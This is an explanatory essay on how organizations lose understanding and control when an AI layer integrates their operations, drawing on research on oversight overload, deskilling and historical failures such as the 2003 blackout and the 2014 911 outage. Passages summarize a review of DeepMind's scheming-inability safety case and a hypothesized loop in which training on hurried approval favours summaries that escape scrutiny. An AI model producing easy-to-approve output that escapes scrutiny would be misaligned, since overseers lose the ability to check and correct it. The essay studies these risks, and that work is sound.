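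A second AI model would be cheaper than a second manager, but its errors may overlap more with the first model's. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although they came from three companies and had little trouble with the other three variants. That is an extreme case from a test built from questions that models fail, so ordinary overlap is probably smaller. Even so, if the second model reads the same tickets and invoices as the first, any errors in those records would affect both.

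### Overseers who cannot keep up

The manager in these examples reads a finished report and has time to think about it. Supervising agents that order parts and close tickets is more demanding. In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that it demands more than people can manage. The same person has to pursue their own task, approve the agent's steps, judge whether each one is accurate and foresee its possible consequences. Because the requests for approval keep coming, people stop reading what they approve. Meanwhile, the agent's reasoning, plans and exchanges with other software pile up faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell and colleagues note that laws and guidelines list what an overseer must be able to do, but seldom address whether a person could do it at every decision.

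They also write that a human in the loop is a real solution only if that person can "independently see into the loop". To show what happens otherwise, they cite research in which experienced programmers who supervised coding agents tended to treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. Because the plan and the actions come from the same agent, comparing them tests only whether the agent is consistent.

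Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could make itself worse. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on whether users approve of the results. A tired manager approves a short, confident summary faster than a long one full of doubts. If developers count that approval as success, training will favour summaries that are easy to approve without much checking, and managers will scrutinize them even less. The paper presents this loop as a possibility and gives no example of a company where it has happened.

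Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize while the work is under way, so the way people adapted to search engines may not carry over to agents. They only partly accept that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, because few users study such material closely and an explanation can itself be wrong.

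Much of their evidence comes from programmers and chatbot users, and some of it is self-reported. A programmer who approves an agent's steps all afternoon is in a different position from a depot manager who reads one page each morning. The argument about volume therefore applies to the carrier mainly where the layer acts by itself, but people need a way to see independently in both cases.

### Losing control of a system that does what it should

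*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how an organization could lose control even if its AI system is not pursuing the wrong goals. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind had published one arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The six reviewers looked for routes to harm that this argument did not cover.

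One of these routes begins with a team that uses AI for low-risk jobs such as documentation and code review. The work is good, so the team gives the model more freedom and checks it less. The model takes over tasks that senior engineers used to do, and eventually it writes most of the new software. The reviewers argue that controlling a system requires understanding its state and being able to intervene when it goes off course. As that understanding shrinks, control degrades "even if the model remains aligned", meaning it still pursues the goals its developers intended. The organization can then no longer recognize when something has gone wrong.

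The parcel carrier followed much the same path when it dropped its morning call. Barrett and colleagues consider this path highly plausible wherever strong oversight is missing, and they point to similar drift in industries with decades of safety experience. However, they identified the path through group discussion and did not observe it at Google.

An ordinary mistake can do damage quickly. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty software that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. No AI was involved and nobody was hiding anything. In the same position, a firm that needed an hour to work out what its systems were doing would have lost the money before it found out.

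### Weber's ruler and the expert official

People in charge depended on better-informed subordinates long before AI. In the chapter on bureaucracy in *Economy and Society* (1921–22), translated in *From Max Weber* (1946), the German sociologist Max Weber compared the political ruler to an amateur facing experts. The ruler may overrule the officials at any time, but the officials have the knowledge needed to decide when to do so, and they write the papers the ruler has to use to judge them. Weber added that officials increase this advantage by keeping what they know secret.

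An AI layer can put a manager in the ruler's position even if it doesn't seek power or secrecy. In some ways the manager is better off than the ruler, because the manager can question the layer for an hour, follow its sources, and test it on last year's records, whose outcomes are known. A senior official would soon leave a minister who did the same to them.

But Weber's officials were many people, with careers to protect and rivals in other departments. They disagreed, leaked and occasionally resigned in protest. Rulers used this by appointing councils in which experts could check one another. A company cannot do the same by running twenty copies of one model, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes.

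### Haven't managers always relied on reports they could not check?

People can oversee an organization while trusting reports about things they don't check themselves, and large organizations have always relied on this. In a company with a fleet of vans, for example, the chief executive can't personally count the vans, and most depot managers don't inspect the brakes.

The carrier's managers used to have several reporters, so they didn't check the mechanic's report and didn't need to. If the mechanic said the vans were repaired while a depot manager was still short of five, the contradiction came out on the call, even though nobody had suspected anything. Having several reporters also helps with omissions, since one person will often mention what another has left out.

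This reply holds only if the reporters have separate sources, at least one of them has a reason to speak up, and somebody hears them both. Many organizations don't meet these conditions. In a small firm, every figure may come from one bookkeeper. In a larger one, six departments may base their reports on the same spreadsheet, or staff may have learned not to contradict the boss. Such organizations lose little by adopting an AI layer, because it replaces one unchecked source with another that is probably better.

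The layer may even be the best tool yet for finding contradictions, since it can compare every workshop ticket with every invoice and every van's sensor data, which no morning call could do. This works only if the layer shows people the contradictions it finds and the records keep coming from separate people and instruments. Once the layer's own agents write the tickets and order the parts, the records will agree because the same system produced them.

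Suppose that under the old arrangement two people reported on each problem, each missed 20% of problems, and a fifth of those misses had a common cause. Under the beta-factor model, both would miss the same problem 6.6% of the time. A layer that misses 5% does better by itself, even if the managers who read its reports catch nothing more. The argument from comparison therefore shows that the remaining mistakes will be harder for anyone to notice, not that an organization with a sole holder will make more mistakes.

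The carrier would do best to keep one of the old reporters, with a separate source, alongside the layer. If their misses were unrelated, only 1% of problems would escape both. But of every hundred problems, the reporter would catch only four that the layer had missed, so the job would be easy to cut.

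## Do people lose the ability to understand operations without the system?

Whoever does that job also stays in practice at finding out what is going on. If the carrier cuts the job, managers will have to do this work themselves when the layer fails, perhaps for the first time in years. *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), describes the same problem in cockpits and in process plants such as chemical works.

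### Automation removes the practice that a takeover needs

Designers tend to automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people. In a plant, that usually means watching the automatic controls and taking over when they fail. Bainbridge argued that taking over is the harder job, and that automation removes the practice it depends on. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. This sense of timing fades with disuse, so an operator who has spent years watching may perform like a beginner when taking over. Operators also tend to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

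Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too. People remember best what they use often, and they learn what works by trying it and seeing the result, which a classroom course can't replace. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of the time, and Bainbridge feared that these plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators would never have the chance to learn.

Operators also need to know the current state of the process, and this knowledge goes out of date within hours. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. By the time they took over, they had formed a set of predictions and decisions about it, which is more useful than a list of readings. An operator who has to take over without warning has none of this, and must act on very little information until they have had time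 to look around and think.

Watching the screens is a poor substitute for doing the work. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A depot manager who initials the AI system's summary every morning may likewise not notice what it says.

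Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, calls a similar problem the automation conundrum: the more reliable the automation, the less able its overseers are to take over. Neither argument implies that automation makes things worse overall. According to *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, a 2018 review by Strauch found that many of the ironies of automation remained unresolved, but that aviation had become safer as people learned to deal with them.

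At the parcel carrier, managers could be missing three different things on the morning the layer stops, and each has its own remedy.

| What is missing | Example at the carrier | What repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| A skill somebody has lost | A manager who once traced a missing part in twenty minutes now needs an hour | Practice |
| A skill somebody never acquired | A newer manager has never had to ask finance about a part | Teaching, then practice |
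| Current knowledge | Nobody knows which vans are off the road today | Fresh information from the yard, the workshop and finance |

Training shortens reconstruction time, but only up to a point. In the earlier example, the whole job took six hours, including two to get the vans inspected. Somebody has to inspect them in person, however skilled the managers are. If training halved the other four hours, the job would still take four hours, and the carrier has only two.

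### What happens just after the automation fails

Most experiments on the out-of-the-loop problem test current knowledge, because they are too short for anyone to lose a skill. In one published in 1995, Endsley and a colleague gave people an expert system (a program that applies rules to reach a recommendation) to help with a navigation task, and then the system failed. People with low awareness of the situation took longer to make decisions after the failure. The amount of control they had kept strongly affected their awareness. The most likely explanation was that people with more automation had taken in information passively instead of working with it.

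A later experiment (Kaber and Endsley, 1997, *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*) compared ten ways of dividing a task between a person and a computer. Thirty students tried to remove coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached its centre. The boxes moved at different speeds and carried rewards and penalties. Students couldn't remove them all, so they had to plan. The ten ways differed in whether the student, the computer or both watched the screen, proposed plans, chose one and carried it out.

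Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times without warning and left the student to work by hand for a minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the simulation three times and asked questions that tested perception, comprehension and projection.

While the automation worked, students handled the most boxes when they did the planning and the computer helped carry out their choices. One such arrangement let them line up several boxes in advance for the computer to process. It worked very well, but students were slow to regain control when the automation failed. They were also slow when the computer had been choosing the plan and processing a queue of boxes. They recovered better if they had been removing boxes one at a time. Kaber and Endsley suggest that students who could queue boxes were thinking about the next ones and paid less attention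 to what was happening now.

How the work was divided between student and computer made no significant difference to what students perceived or predicted, but it did affect comprehension. Students understood the task better when the computer chose the plan, or helped to choose it, than when they did everything by hand, probably because they had more time to look at the screen. Yet one of these arrangements was also among the slowest to recover from, so students could understand the situation well and still struggle to take over. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), a fuller account of the experiment, also reports that automating the choice of plan lowered workload and raised awareness, while taking people out of carrying out the task made recovery worse.

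Both findings are relevant to the carrier. An integrating layer frees managers from collecting facts, and some of them will use the time to think harder about what the facts mean. While the layer is running, they may understand the depots better than they did with the morning call. But they will also have stopped phoning the workshop and finance, which they will need to do when the layer goes down.

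In *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015) tested whether an organization could avoid the problem by letting people choose when to use the automation. They ran the study at Idaho National Laboratory with a simulated chemical plant. Some participants ran the plant by hand, some watched a fully automatic system, and some picked from actions that the software proposed. The rest could hand any of four tasks to the software and take them back when they liked, which the researchers call adaptable automation.

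Of all the versions compared, including manual work, full automation gave the best results in normal running and the worst when a fault occurred. People also had poorer awareness under it. Adaptable automation came close to full automation in normal running, but it did not give people better awareness or help them handle faults better than the version where they picked from proposed actions, though the researchers had expected it to do both. This gives the carrier reason to doubt that managers will stay prepared just because they can hold the morning call whenever they want.

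Across eighteen experiments that compared degrees of automation, more automation generally improved performance while it worked and worsened performance after it failed. Performance after a failure worsened most when the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do, although very few of the experiments covered that step. If this holds for managers, a system that only reports a van shortage should leave them better prepared for a failure than one whose agents also order parts and reassign vans.

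These experiments probably understate the carrier's problem in one respect. When the automation failed, the students still had the boxes in front of them and could start work at once. When an integrating layer stops, managers also lose the display, so they would have to find the information before they could begin to understand it. However, they usually have hours to do so, while the students had seconds.

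### Does a skill fade after people use AI?

Researchers can find out whether a skill fades only by testing people without the AI after they have worked with it for a while. Some of the best evidence comes from medicine, because hospitals keep count of what doctors find.

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the bowel through a camera, and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four centres in Poland, comparing examinations done without AI before and after the centres began using it routinely. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations (226 of 795) and 22.4% of the later ones (145 of 648). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about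 39 more of the 648 later patients.

This looks like deskilling, the loss of a skill because a machine does the work that exercised it. But the study didn't randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI, so something else, such as the mix of patients, may have changed between the two periods. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs proper testing, and a commentary, *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, also advises caution. Because of chance variation across this many examinations, the true fall could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, even if nothing else changed.

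A trial in Norway found no clear decline in experienced endoscopists' detection of polyps after they stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. None of these changes was statistically significant.

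The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian results for experienced endoscopists allow for a fall of up to about five points, and the Polish results allow for a fall as small as 1.6, so a real loss of three points would fit both. The studies also counted different things. In a randomized trial that Sánchez describes, most of the extra adenomas found with AI's help were small, many of them 5 millimetres or less. If endoscopists who have used AI stop noticing the smallest growths, the Polish measure could detect this, but the Norwegian one largely could not. The Norwegian trial had no control group either, and its patients changed somewhat over time, with more having symptoms in the last phase.

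The seven less experienced endoscopists in Norway had each done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial. They found polyps of that size in 31.9% of examinations before AI and 39.5% with it, a clear improvement. The researchers had predicted that the gain would last after they removed the AI. The rate was then 36.3%, but almost none of the difference from the first phase remained once they adjusted for which endoscopists had done the examinations, so the trial detected no lasting improvement from using AI.

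It is harder to say whether AI stopped the seven junior endoscopists from learning. The average examination in the last phase took place about seventeen months after the average one in the first, and a junior endoscopist might be expected to improve in that time. Without a similar group who never used AI, we can't tell whether these seven would have improved without it. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

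Even if the Polish result is right, it is not a good reason to turn the AI off. In the randomized trial, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Suppose using AI lowers this share by six percentage points when the AI is unavailable and raises it by 14.4 points when the AI is on. Doctors would then find adenomas in more patients overall unless the AI was unavailable for at least about 70% of examinations. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different hospitals.

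The same reasoning doesn't apply to the carrier. A hospital whose AI is off for a day misses a few findings among many examinations. But all the carrier's depots get their information from the same layer, so an outage on one icy day could cost more than the layer saved in a year.

### Having a skill and not using it

A manager may be able to work out what is happening at a depot and still accept a wrong account of it from the AI system. This is automation bias. Unlike deskilling, it appears while the system is running.

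In the studies Sánchez reviews, people who read medical images became much less accurate when the AI made a wrong suggestion. They also did worse when it missed a cancer, an error that resembles an omission in a layer's summary. In another study, a model's wrong advice misled physicians despite their training in AI literacy. Sánchez warns that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weak designs, so the size and duration of these effects are still unknown.

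People can also trust a machine too little. In a randomized trial of diagnostic reasoning, physicians scored about the same with access to GPT-4 (76%) as without it (74%), while the model alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is old now, but the result shows that physicians can have access to better answers and fail to benefit from them.

An organization would need to test separately whether its managers can still build a picture of operations with the AI system turned off, and whether they notice a planted error when it is on. A veteran who ran the morning operations call before the system was introduced might pass the first test easily but fail the second, because the system has been right for so long.

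Asking managers how they would do without the layer is a poor substitute for either test. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes a 2025 trial by METR, an independent AI evaluator, in which experienced programmers worked on large projects they knew well. They took 19% longer with AI tools, yet believed the tools had sped them up. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown may no longer hold. But if programmers can misjudge how a tool affects their speed on work they know well, managers can misjudge how much of their understanding depends on the layer.

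### What an organization loses

An endoscopist who loses a skill can get it back by practising. Employees' shared understanding of their organization also depends on how they learn from one another, so it can decline even if each of them is as capable as before.

In the interview *Being Smart About Smart Tech*, from Texas McCombs (the business school of the University of Texas at Austin), Professor Sirkka Jarvenpaa describes organizational learning as a social process in which people pass on tricks of the trade, argue, and solve problems together. Sometimes they notice from a speaker's face that something is wrong before anyone can say what it is, and they find the words by talking about it. Jarvenpaa also points out that answers from AI tools leave out "what is not known". The article behind the interview reviews existing research and doesn't measure how much organizations learn or forget.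 Jarvenpaa supports using the technology, provided people keep discussing and questioning its answers.

The carrier's morning call was a social process of this kind, and new managers lose the most when it ends. A manager who joined while the call was still running might blame careless drivers for the missing vans, and the mechanic and finance would explain the real cause. After a few months of being corrected in front of fourteen colleagues, the manager would have learned that a missing part sometimes means a payment problem, and that a workshop ticket marked "done" doesn't always mean the van is back. A manager who joins now gets the right answer from the layer on the first day, but hasn't learned how to work it out.

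A layer could also teach newcomers well. They can ask it a hundred basic questions without annoying anybody, and Jarvenpaa suggests having the model question users to check how well they understand its answers. Whether newcomers learn more or less with a layer than they did on the call will depend on whether anyone expects them to work things out, because most will just take the answer if the job requires nothing more.

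The carrier's staff also forget who knows what, which is the part of transactive memory that needs constant upkeep. When they spoke on a call every morning, they noticed when someone new in finance took over suppliers. Without the call, a manager's knowledge of whom to ask goes out of date as colleagues leave.

Departures speed this up. Fifteen people on a call make 105 pairs who know each other's work. If a fifth of them leave each year, about eight remain after three years and make only 28 pairs, so the carrier keeps just over half the people but only about a quarter of the working relationships. When the carrier still held the call, newcomers replaced the lost pairs within weeks. They no longer do, because everyone now deals with the layer. Real departures are less regular, and not every pair matters, but relationships still disappear faster than people do, so the number of experienced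 staff will overstate how prepared the carrier is.

A layer can preserve some of what people know when they leave. If the head mechanic spends twenty years writing notes on tickets, the layer can search them all after the mechanic retires, which is more than most companies manage today. But if people can find and combine those notes only through the layer, they lose access to them whenever it stops working.

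Rohde explains why managers might allow this without intending it. An AI system's output looks like the work of skilled staff, so managers conclude that they have replaced the skill. They hire fewer people, and fewer beginners learn the work. The harm appears much later, when something unusual breaks and few people understand why the system behaves as it does. This year's accounts show the reduced hiring but not the lost ability to recover. Rohde presents this as a theory built from research on programming and labour markets. Most of that research concerns the quality of AI's work or the demand for workers, not how a firm's understanding changes over ten years.

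*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a literature review, lists deskilling among the risks of AI in management and says that people who rely on AI recommendations may lose judgement they built up through experience. It gives no estimate of how many managers lose that judgement, or how quickly.

### One person and one task

The experiments above test one person at a time on a single task, often for a few minutes. None tests whether a group of managers can rebuild an understanding of a whole organization, and published tests of that kind are hard to find, if any exist. The closest is probably the Idaho National Laboratory experiment, whose simulated plant had several connected processes and rules that changed during a trial, though it was still a single plant shown on one screen.

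Specialists disagree about how far such results apply, even within industry. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to Kaber, agree that models of levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that researchers should move away from constrained, artificial situations. Managers' office work resembles a student's task of removing coloured boxes even less than industrial work does.

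Researchers could test directly for a loss of understanding by comparing two similar groups of managers, one that had worked with a layer for a year and one that had never had one. They would give both groups the same morning's problem without the layer and record how long each group needed and what it got wrong. They would have to vary how many of the managers had done the job before the layer arrived. Otherwise the result might only show that former manual operators still have their old skills, a concern Bainbridge raised in 1983.

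Unlike a single operator, a group can divide the work, and one member may remember what another has forgotten. Members can also phone a depot, while a pilot has to rely on the cockpit instruments. But they can divide the work only if they know who can do what, which a single operator never has to find out. A group might therefore recover much better than the experiments suggest if it has kept up its contacts, and might do worse if it has let them lapse.

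## What happened when control rooms lost their integrated picture?

Electricity control rooms resemble the parcel carrier more closely than those experiments do, because operators work in teams, look after a whole network and can phone other people who are watching it too. On 14 August 2003, the operators at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, lost an important part of their picture of the grid. They didn't realize it for more than an hour, although several callers told them things their screens didn't show. Shortly after four that afternoon, a blackout hit parts of eight US states and Ontario, affecting an estimated 50 million people. Some places had no power for four days.

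### The alarms stop at FirstEnergy

Grid operators monitor and control the transmission network with software called an energy management system, an older kind of integrating layer that doesn't use AI. Instruments in substations send the software voltages, power flows and switch positions, often every few seconds. Nobody can watch all the readings at once, so the software sounds an alarm when a switch changes position or a reading passes its limit, and operators learn to wait for the alarms.

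According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14 while processing a single event. New data piled up behind that event and overflowed the space set aside for it. The rest of the system kept collecting valid readings. The operators could have checked the grid by paging through their screens, but they had no reason to because nothing warned them that the alarms had failed.

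The trouble then spread to other functions. At 14:41 the server running the alarm software failed, and the system moved that server's programs, including the stalled alarm program, to a backup server, which failed thirteen minutes later. This was a common-cause failure. A second server protects against a broken machine, but not against a fault in a program that both machines run. The operators' screens, which normally refreshed within three seconds, sometimes took 59 seconds. Paper charts in the control room kept scrolling while their pens drew a flat line at the last valid reading, and investigators found no sign that anyone noticed.

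FirstEnergy's computer staff knew the servers had failed because automatic pages had alerted them. By 15:08 they had restarted the main server, and its start-up checks showed every expected program running, including the alarm program, which was still frozen. The computer staff didn't ask the control room whether alarms were coming in again, and investigators found no indication that they had told the operators about the failure. The computer staff first learned that the alarms weren't working when an operator told them at 15:42.

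Meanwhile FirstEnergy was losing 345-kilovolt lines, the main routes for power into the Cleveland and Akron area.

| Time | What happened | What FirstEnergy's operators learned |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalls | Nothing |
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line disconnects and reconnects | A neighbouring utility phones at 14:32, but an operator dismisses the report |
| 14:54 | Both servers are down | Screens slow down and charts go flat, but nobody explains why |
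| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line disconnects | No alarm |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line disconnects | The regional coordinator phones at 15:36 to discuss what would happen if this line failed, unaware that it already has |
| 15:41 | The Star–South Canton line disconnects for good | The neighbouring utility reports it, and an operator finally checks the switches |
| 15:42 | | An operator tells the computer staff about the alarms |
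| 16:06 | The Sammis–Star line disconnects, and the blackout begins to spread | |

The operators had 112 minutes between the alarm failure and the start of the cascade, but they did not tell the computer staff until 88 minutes had passed. Rebuilding the picture might not have taken long, because the readings were still on the system and the operators could phone their neighbours. As in the earlier example of a carrier that suspects nothing for six hours, most of the delay came before anyone started rebuilding it.

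### Why nobody noticed the silence

The afternoon is a clear example of a silent failure. An operator who hears no alarm may have a healthy grid or a broken alarm system, and the two look the same. (An attacker could produce the same calm screen on purpose.)

Still, a lack of alarms is evidence of a fault if people know how many to expect. If alarms arrive at random, at an average of λ per hour, the probability that a working system stays quiet for *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*). A control room that averages four alarms an hour will get none for a whole hour only 1.8% of the time, so an operator who notices such a gap should be suspicious. If it averages one every two hours, it will have a quiet hour 61% of the time.

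The rates here are invented, and alarms on a real grid tend to come in bursts, which makes quiet spells more common than the formula suggests. Few people keep track of alarms that haven't sounded. Still, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force counts the missing alarms among the many clues available that afternoon. A separate alarm for failures of the alarm system would be more dependable, but FirstEnergy's software lacked one.

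An AI layer's summary has the same problem. If the carrier's summary includes no supplier problems for two weeks, there may have been none, or the layer may have stopped receiving the suppliers' messages. A screen listing the latest message from each source, with its time, would show which explanation is right.

### Callers who knew more than the screen

FirstEnergy's operators had independent sources of information. American Electric Power (AEP), the neighbouring utility, had its own instruments at its end of the Star–South Canton line and phoned at least three times. The Perry nuclear plant phoned about what looked like line failures nearby, and FirstEnergy's own eastern control centre also asked about possible line failures. The regional coordinator and a neighbouring coordinator phoned about possible overloads.

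The operator who took AEP's first call had no alarm or log entry to match it, so he concluded that the report was wrong or irrelevant to his system, and he didn't follow up. The operators were judging newer information against an outdated picture and rejecting whatever conflicted with it.

One such call is weak evidence, and a sensible operator might well doubt it. Suppose the alarms have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being broken. When they work, one caller in 50 reports a line failure by mistake, and when they are broken and lines are failing, every caller reports one. Each call that the screen does not confirm then makes the odds of broken alarms 50 times higher. The probability is about 5% after one call, 71% after two and 99% after three, provided the callers are not repeating each other.

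The first dismissal is therefore easier to excuse than the later ones. But someone has to put the calls together. If three operators take one call each and don't tell each other, each sees only a 5% chance that the alarms are faulty. The carrier would face the same risk if one customer complained to a driver, another to a depot and a third to the head office, and each employee checked the layer and found nothing.

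FirstEnergy also had reason to start with an estimate higher than 1 in 1,000. Its staff told investigators that the alarm software had failed before, though not in this way, and the company had already decided to replace the whole system.

Some callers were more independent of FirstEnergy's systems than others. AEP measured its own end of the line, but the regional coordinator's data about FirstEnergy's lines came partly from FirstEnergy's energy management system, which kept sending accurate readings to others after its alarms had stopped. That feed was useful on the day because the fault lay in the alarm program. If the system had been collecting wrong readings, it would have sent those to the coordinator too, and the feed would have been useless as a check.

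### The coordinator's own model fails

The regional coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), was supposed to see trouble that a single utility might miss. Its main tool was a state estimator, a program that uses a mathematical model of the grid to find the voltages and power flows that best fit incomplete measurements. A second program uses that result to calculate what would happen if one more line or power plant failed. In Endsley's terms, the alarms provide perception and the second program provides projection.

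At about 12:15 the state estimator produced a result with too large an error. A line was out of service, but the model still treated it as in use because nobody had yet linked its status to the software. An analyst corrected the status and had a good result by 13:00. While working on the problem, he had switched off the timer that ran the program every five minutes, and he forgot to switch it back on before he went to lunch.

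Someone discovered this around 14:40. The estimator failed again when it restarted, because another line, Stuart–Atlanta, had touched a tree and disconnected at 14:02. That line belonged to a utility in a neighbouring coordinator's area, and the model did not receive its status automatically either. At 15:09 an engineer suggested that this line was the problem, but an operator told him, wrongly, that it was in service. The engineer spent the next twenty minutes trying to make the model work on that assumption, until a phone call to the neighbouring coordinator established that the line was out. The tools were back in full automatic operation at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade.

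Investigators later simulated the afternoon with and without the Stuart–Atlanta line and found that its loss made no significant difference to FirstEnergy's grid. The line contributed to the blackout only because it was missing from a model, which then couldn't produce warnings about lines that did matter. The more data an integrating layer collects, the more opportunities there are for an error in an unimportant detail to spoil the output people need.

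FirstEnergy's alarms and MISO's model failed on the same afternoon for unrelated reasons, which shows that two organizations can lose their integrated picture of the grid at once by coincidence. MISO also regarded its tools as still under development in August 2003, so its model was not yet a mature safeguard.

### Trees, a lost power plant and a missing calculation

FirstEnergy's three lines disconnected because they touched trees. They were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency limits, so they should have stayed in service if the space beneath them had been clear. FirstEnergy inspected its lines from the air twice a year, and notes from 2001 and 2002 recorded many places where trees and brush needed cutting.

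The loss of a large generating unit on Lake Erie at 13:31 was another critical step. In the investigators' simulations, with that unit in service, the grid could have lost the first line and then survived further failures without exceeding emergency limits. Without it, the grid became unsafe at 15:05, and operators needed to act.

With working alarms, the operators would have learned of the first line's loss an hour before the cascade, but not necessarily how dangerous it was. After losing the generating unit, FirstEnergy didn't calculate what a further failure would do, and it didn't routinely make such calculations. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force therefore lists poor understanding of the system as a separate cause, alongside inadequate situational awareness, untrimmed trees and weak support from the coordinator.

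The blackout is strong evidence that losing their integrated picture can stop people from dealing with a problem in time. It is much weaker evidence of how often this will happen, because the operators needed their alarms that day only after several other things had gone wrong.

### London's ambulances, 1992

FirstEnergy's operators trusted their system too much, while staff at the London Ambulance Service had no confidence in theirs but still could not make up for its mistakes.

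On 26 October 1992, managers at the London Ambulance Service began relying entirely on software to decide which ambulance should go to each emergency. The South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) concluded that neither the software nor its users were ready. The program was incomplete, and some crews and control staff had not finished their training.

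The software needed near-perfect information about where every vehicle was and whether it was free, and it didn't get it. Some status reports arrived late, staff doubted the equipment that located vehicles, and the communications network was overloaded. When the information was wrong, the software produced more exception messages for staff to sort out. Ambulances were delayed, and people still waiting phoned again. The software failed to recognize many of these calls as duplicates, so it could treat one emergency as two that each needed a vehicle.

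The Independent described the result as 48 hours of chaos. Calls disappeared, others went to an answering machine, some incidents got more than one ambulance, and some ambulances took several hours to arrive. Tech Monitor reported about 600 more emergency calls on the Monday than the usual 2,300 or so. The inquiry found that the two days had not been exceptionally busy and that the increase came largely from duplicates and repeat calls. If all 600 were repeats, about one call in five that day concerned an emergency that somebody had already reported.

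On those two days the computer mostly did what its designers had intended and did not fail in a technical sense, but its information was too poor for the design. The carrier's layer could make a similar mistake without crashing, for instance by sending a second mechanic to a van because the first hadn't reported back.

The control staff had also lost the means to keep a picture of their own. They had no paper backup. Managers had rearranged the room, so staff sat in unfamiliar places and found it harder to work with the colleagues they had solved problems with before. In terms of Stanton and colleagues' theory, the service had damaged the links between people just as it was starting to depend on the software. Dispatchers who distrusted the system had no other way to find out which ambulance was nearest.

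A second failure, on 4 November, was easier to recognize. A minor programming error crashed the system, the switch to its backup failed because nobody had tested it properly, and operators went back to pen and paper. They were better prepared for this because the control room had already returned to a partly manual method on the afternoon of 27 October, with incident details printed out. Dispatchers who had never worked on paper would have had a harder time.

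The London failure is poor evidence about mature systems. The inquiry drew 26 conclusions about the software project alone, citing problems such as an impossible timetable, an inexperienced supplier and poor project management. It also found deep mistrust between managers and staff. Union representatives said people had died because of the failure, but no coroner's court had concluded that a late ambulance caused a death. The inquiry thought London would benefit from computer dispatch and recommended that the service continue planning for it, in stages and with tested backups.

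### Eighty-one call centres and one counter

In April 2014 a fault at one site in Colorado stopped 911 calls from reaching local emergency centres across seven US states. A company called Intrado routed calls in the affected areas to the right local centre from Englewood, Colorado, with a second site in Miami. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, investigated the failure in *April 2014 Multistate 911 Outage* (2014).

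The cause was an arbitrary upper limit that somebody had set on the call counter in Intrado's software. When the count passed the limit on the night of 9–10 April, the Englewood site stopped routing calls. Urgent Communications' *Multistate 911 outage could lead to changes in emergency-calling regulations, operations* reports that the outage affected 81 centres, including every one in Washington State. According to APCO, an association for public-safety communications workers, more than 11 million people had no 911 service for up to six hours, and over 6,600 calls failed to get through.

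That comes to about 80 lost calls for each centre. Dispatchers still had their local knowledge and working equipment, but they couldn't see calls that never arrived. The outage ran from late at night into the early morning, when a small centre might expect long gaps between calls anyway, so its staff could have inferred very little from the silence. IEEE Spectrum reported that no deaths resulted from people being unable to reach 911, and credited the hour and the calm weather.

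The Miami site could have taken over almost at once. According to HotHardware, it took six hours because nobody identified the problem quickly, and service returned immediately when somebody did. As at FirstEnergy, people spent most of the outage not knowing what was wrong. The FCC announced fines of $16 million for the telephone company CenturyLink and $1.4 million for Intrado. It concluded that basic safeguards would have prevented the outage and that the companies had not told the affected centres in time.

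Intrado had consolidated work for several states at two sites because it was cheaper. Threatpost quotes the FCC's finding that such consolidation can create "too much dependence on a few critical elements" if companies don't maintain proper alternatives. Urgent Communications' *FCC Chairman Wheeler describes multistate 911 outage report as ‘terrifying’* reports that the chairman, Tom Wheeler, pointed out that a hurricane in Miami that night might have knocked out the backup too, and argued for spreading the work over more places.

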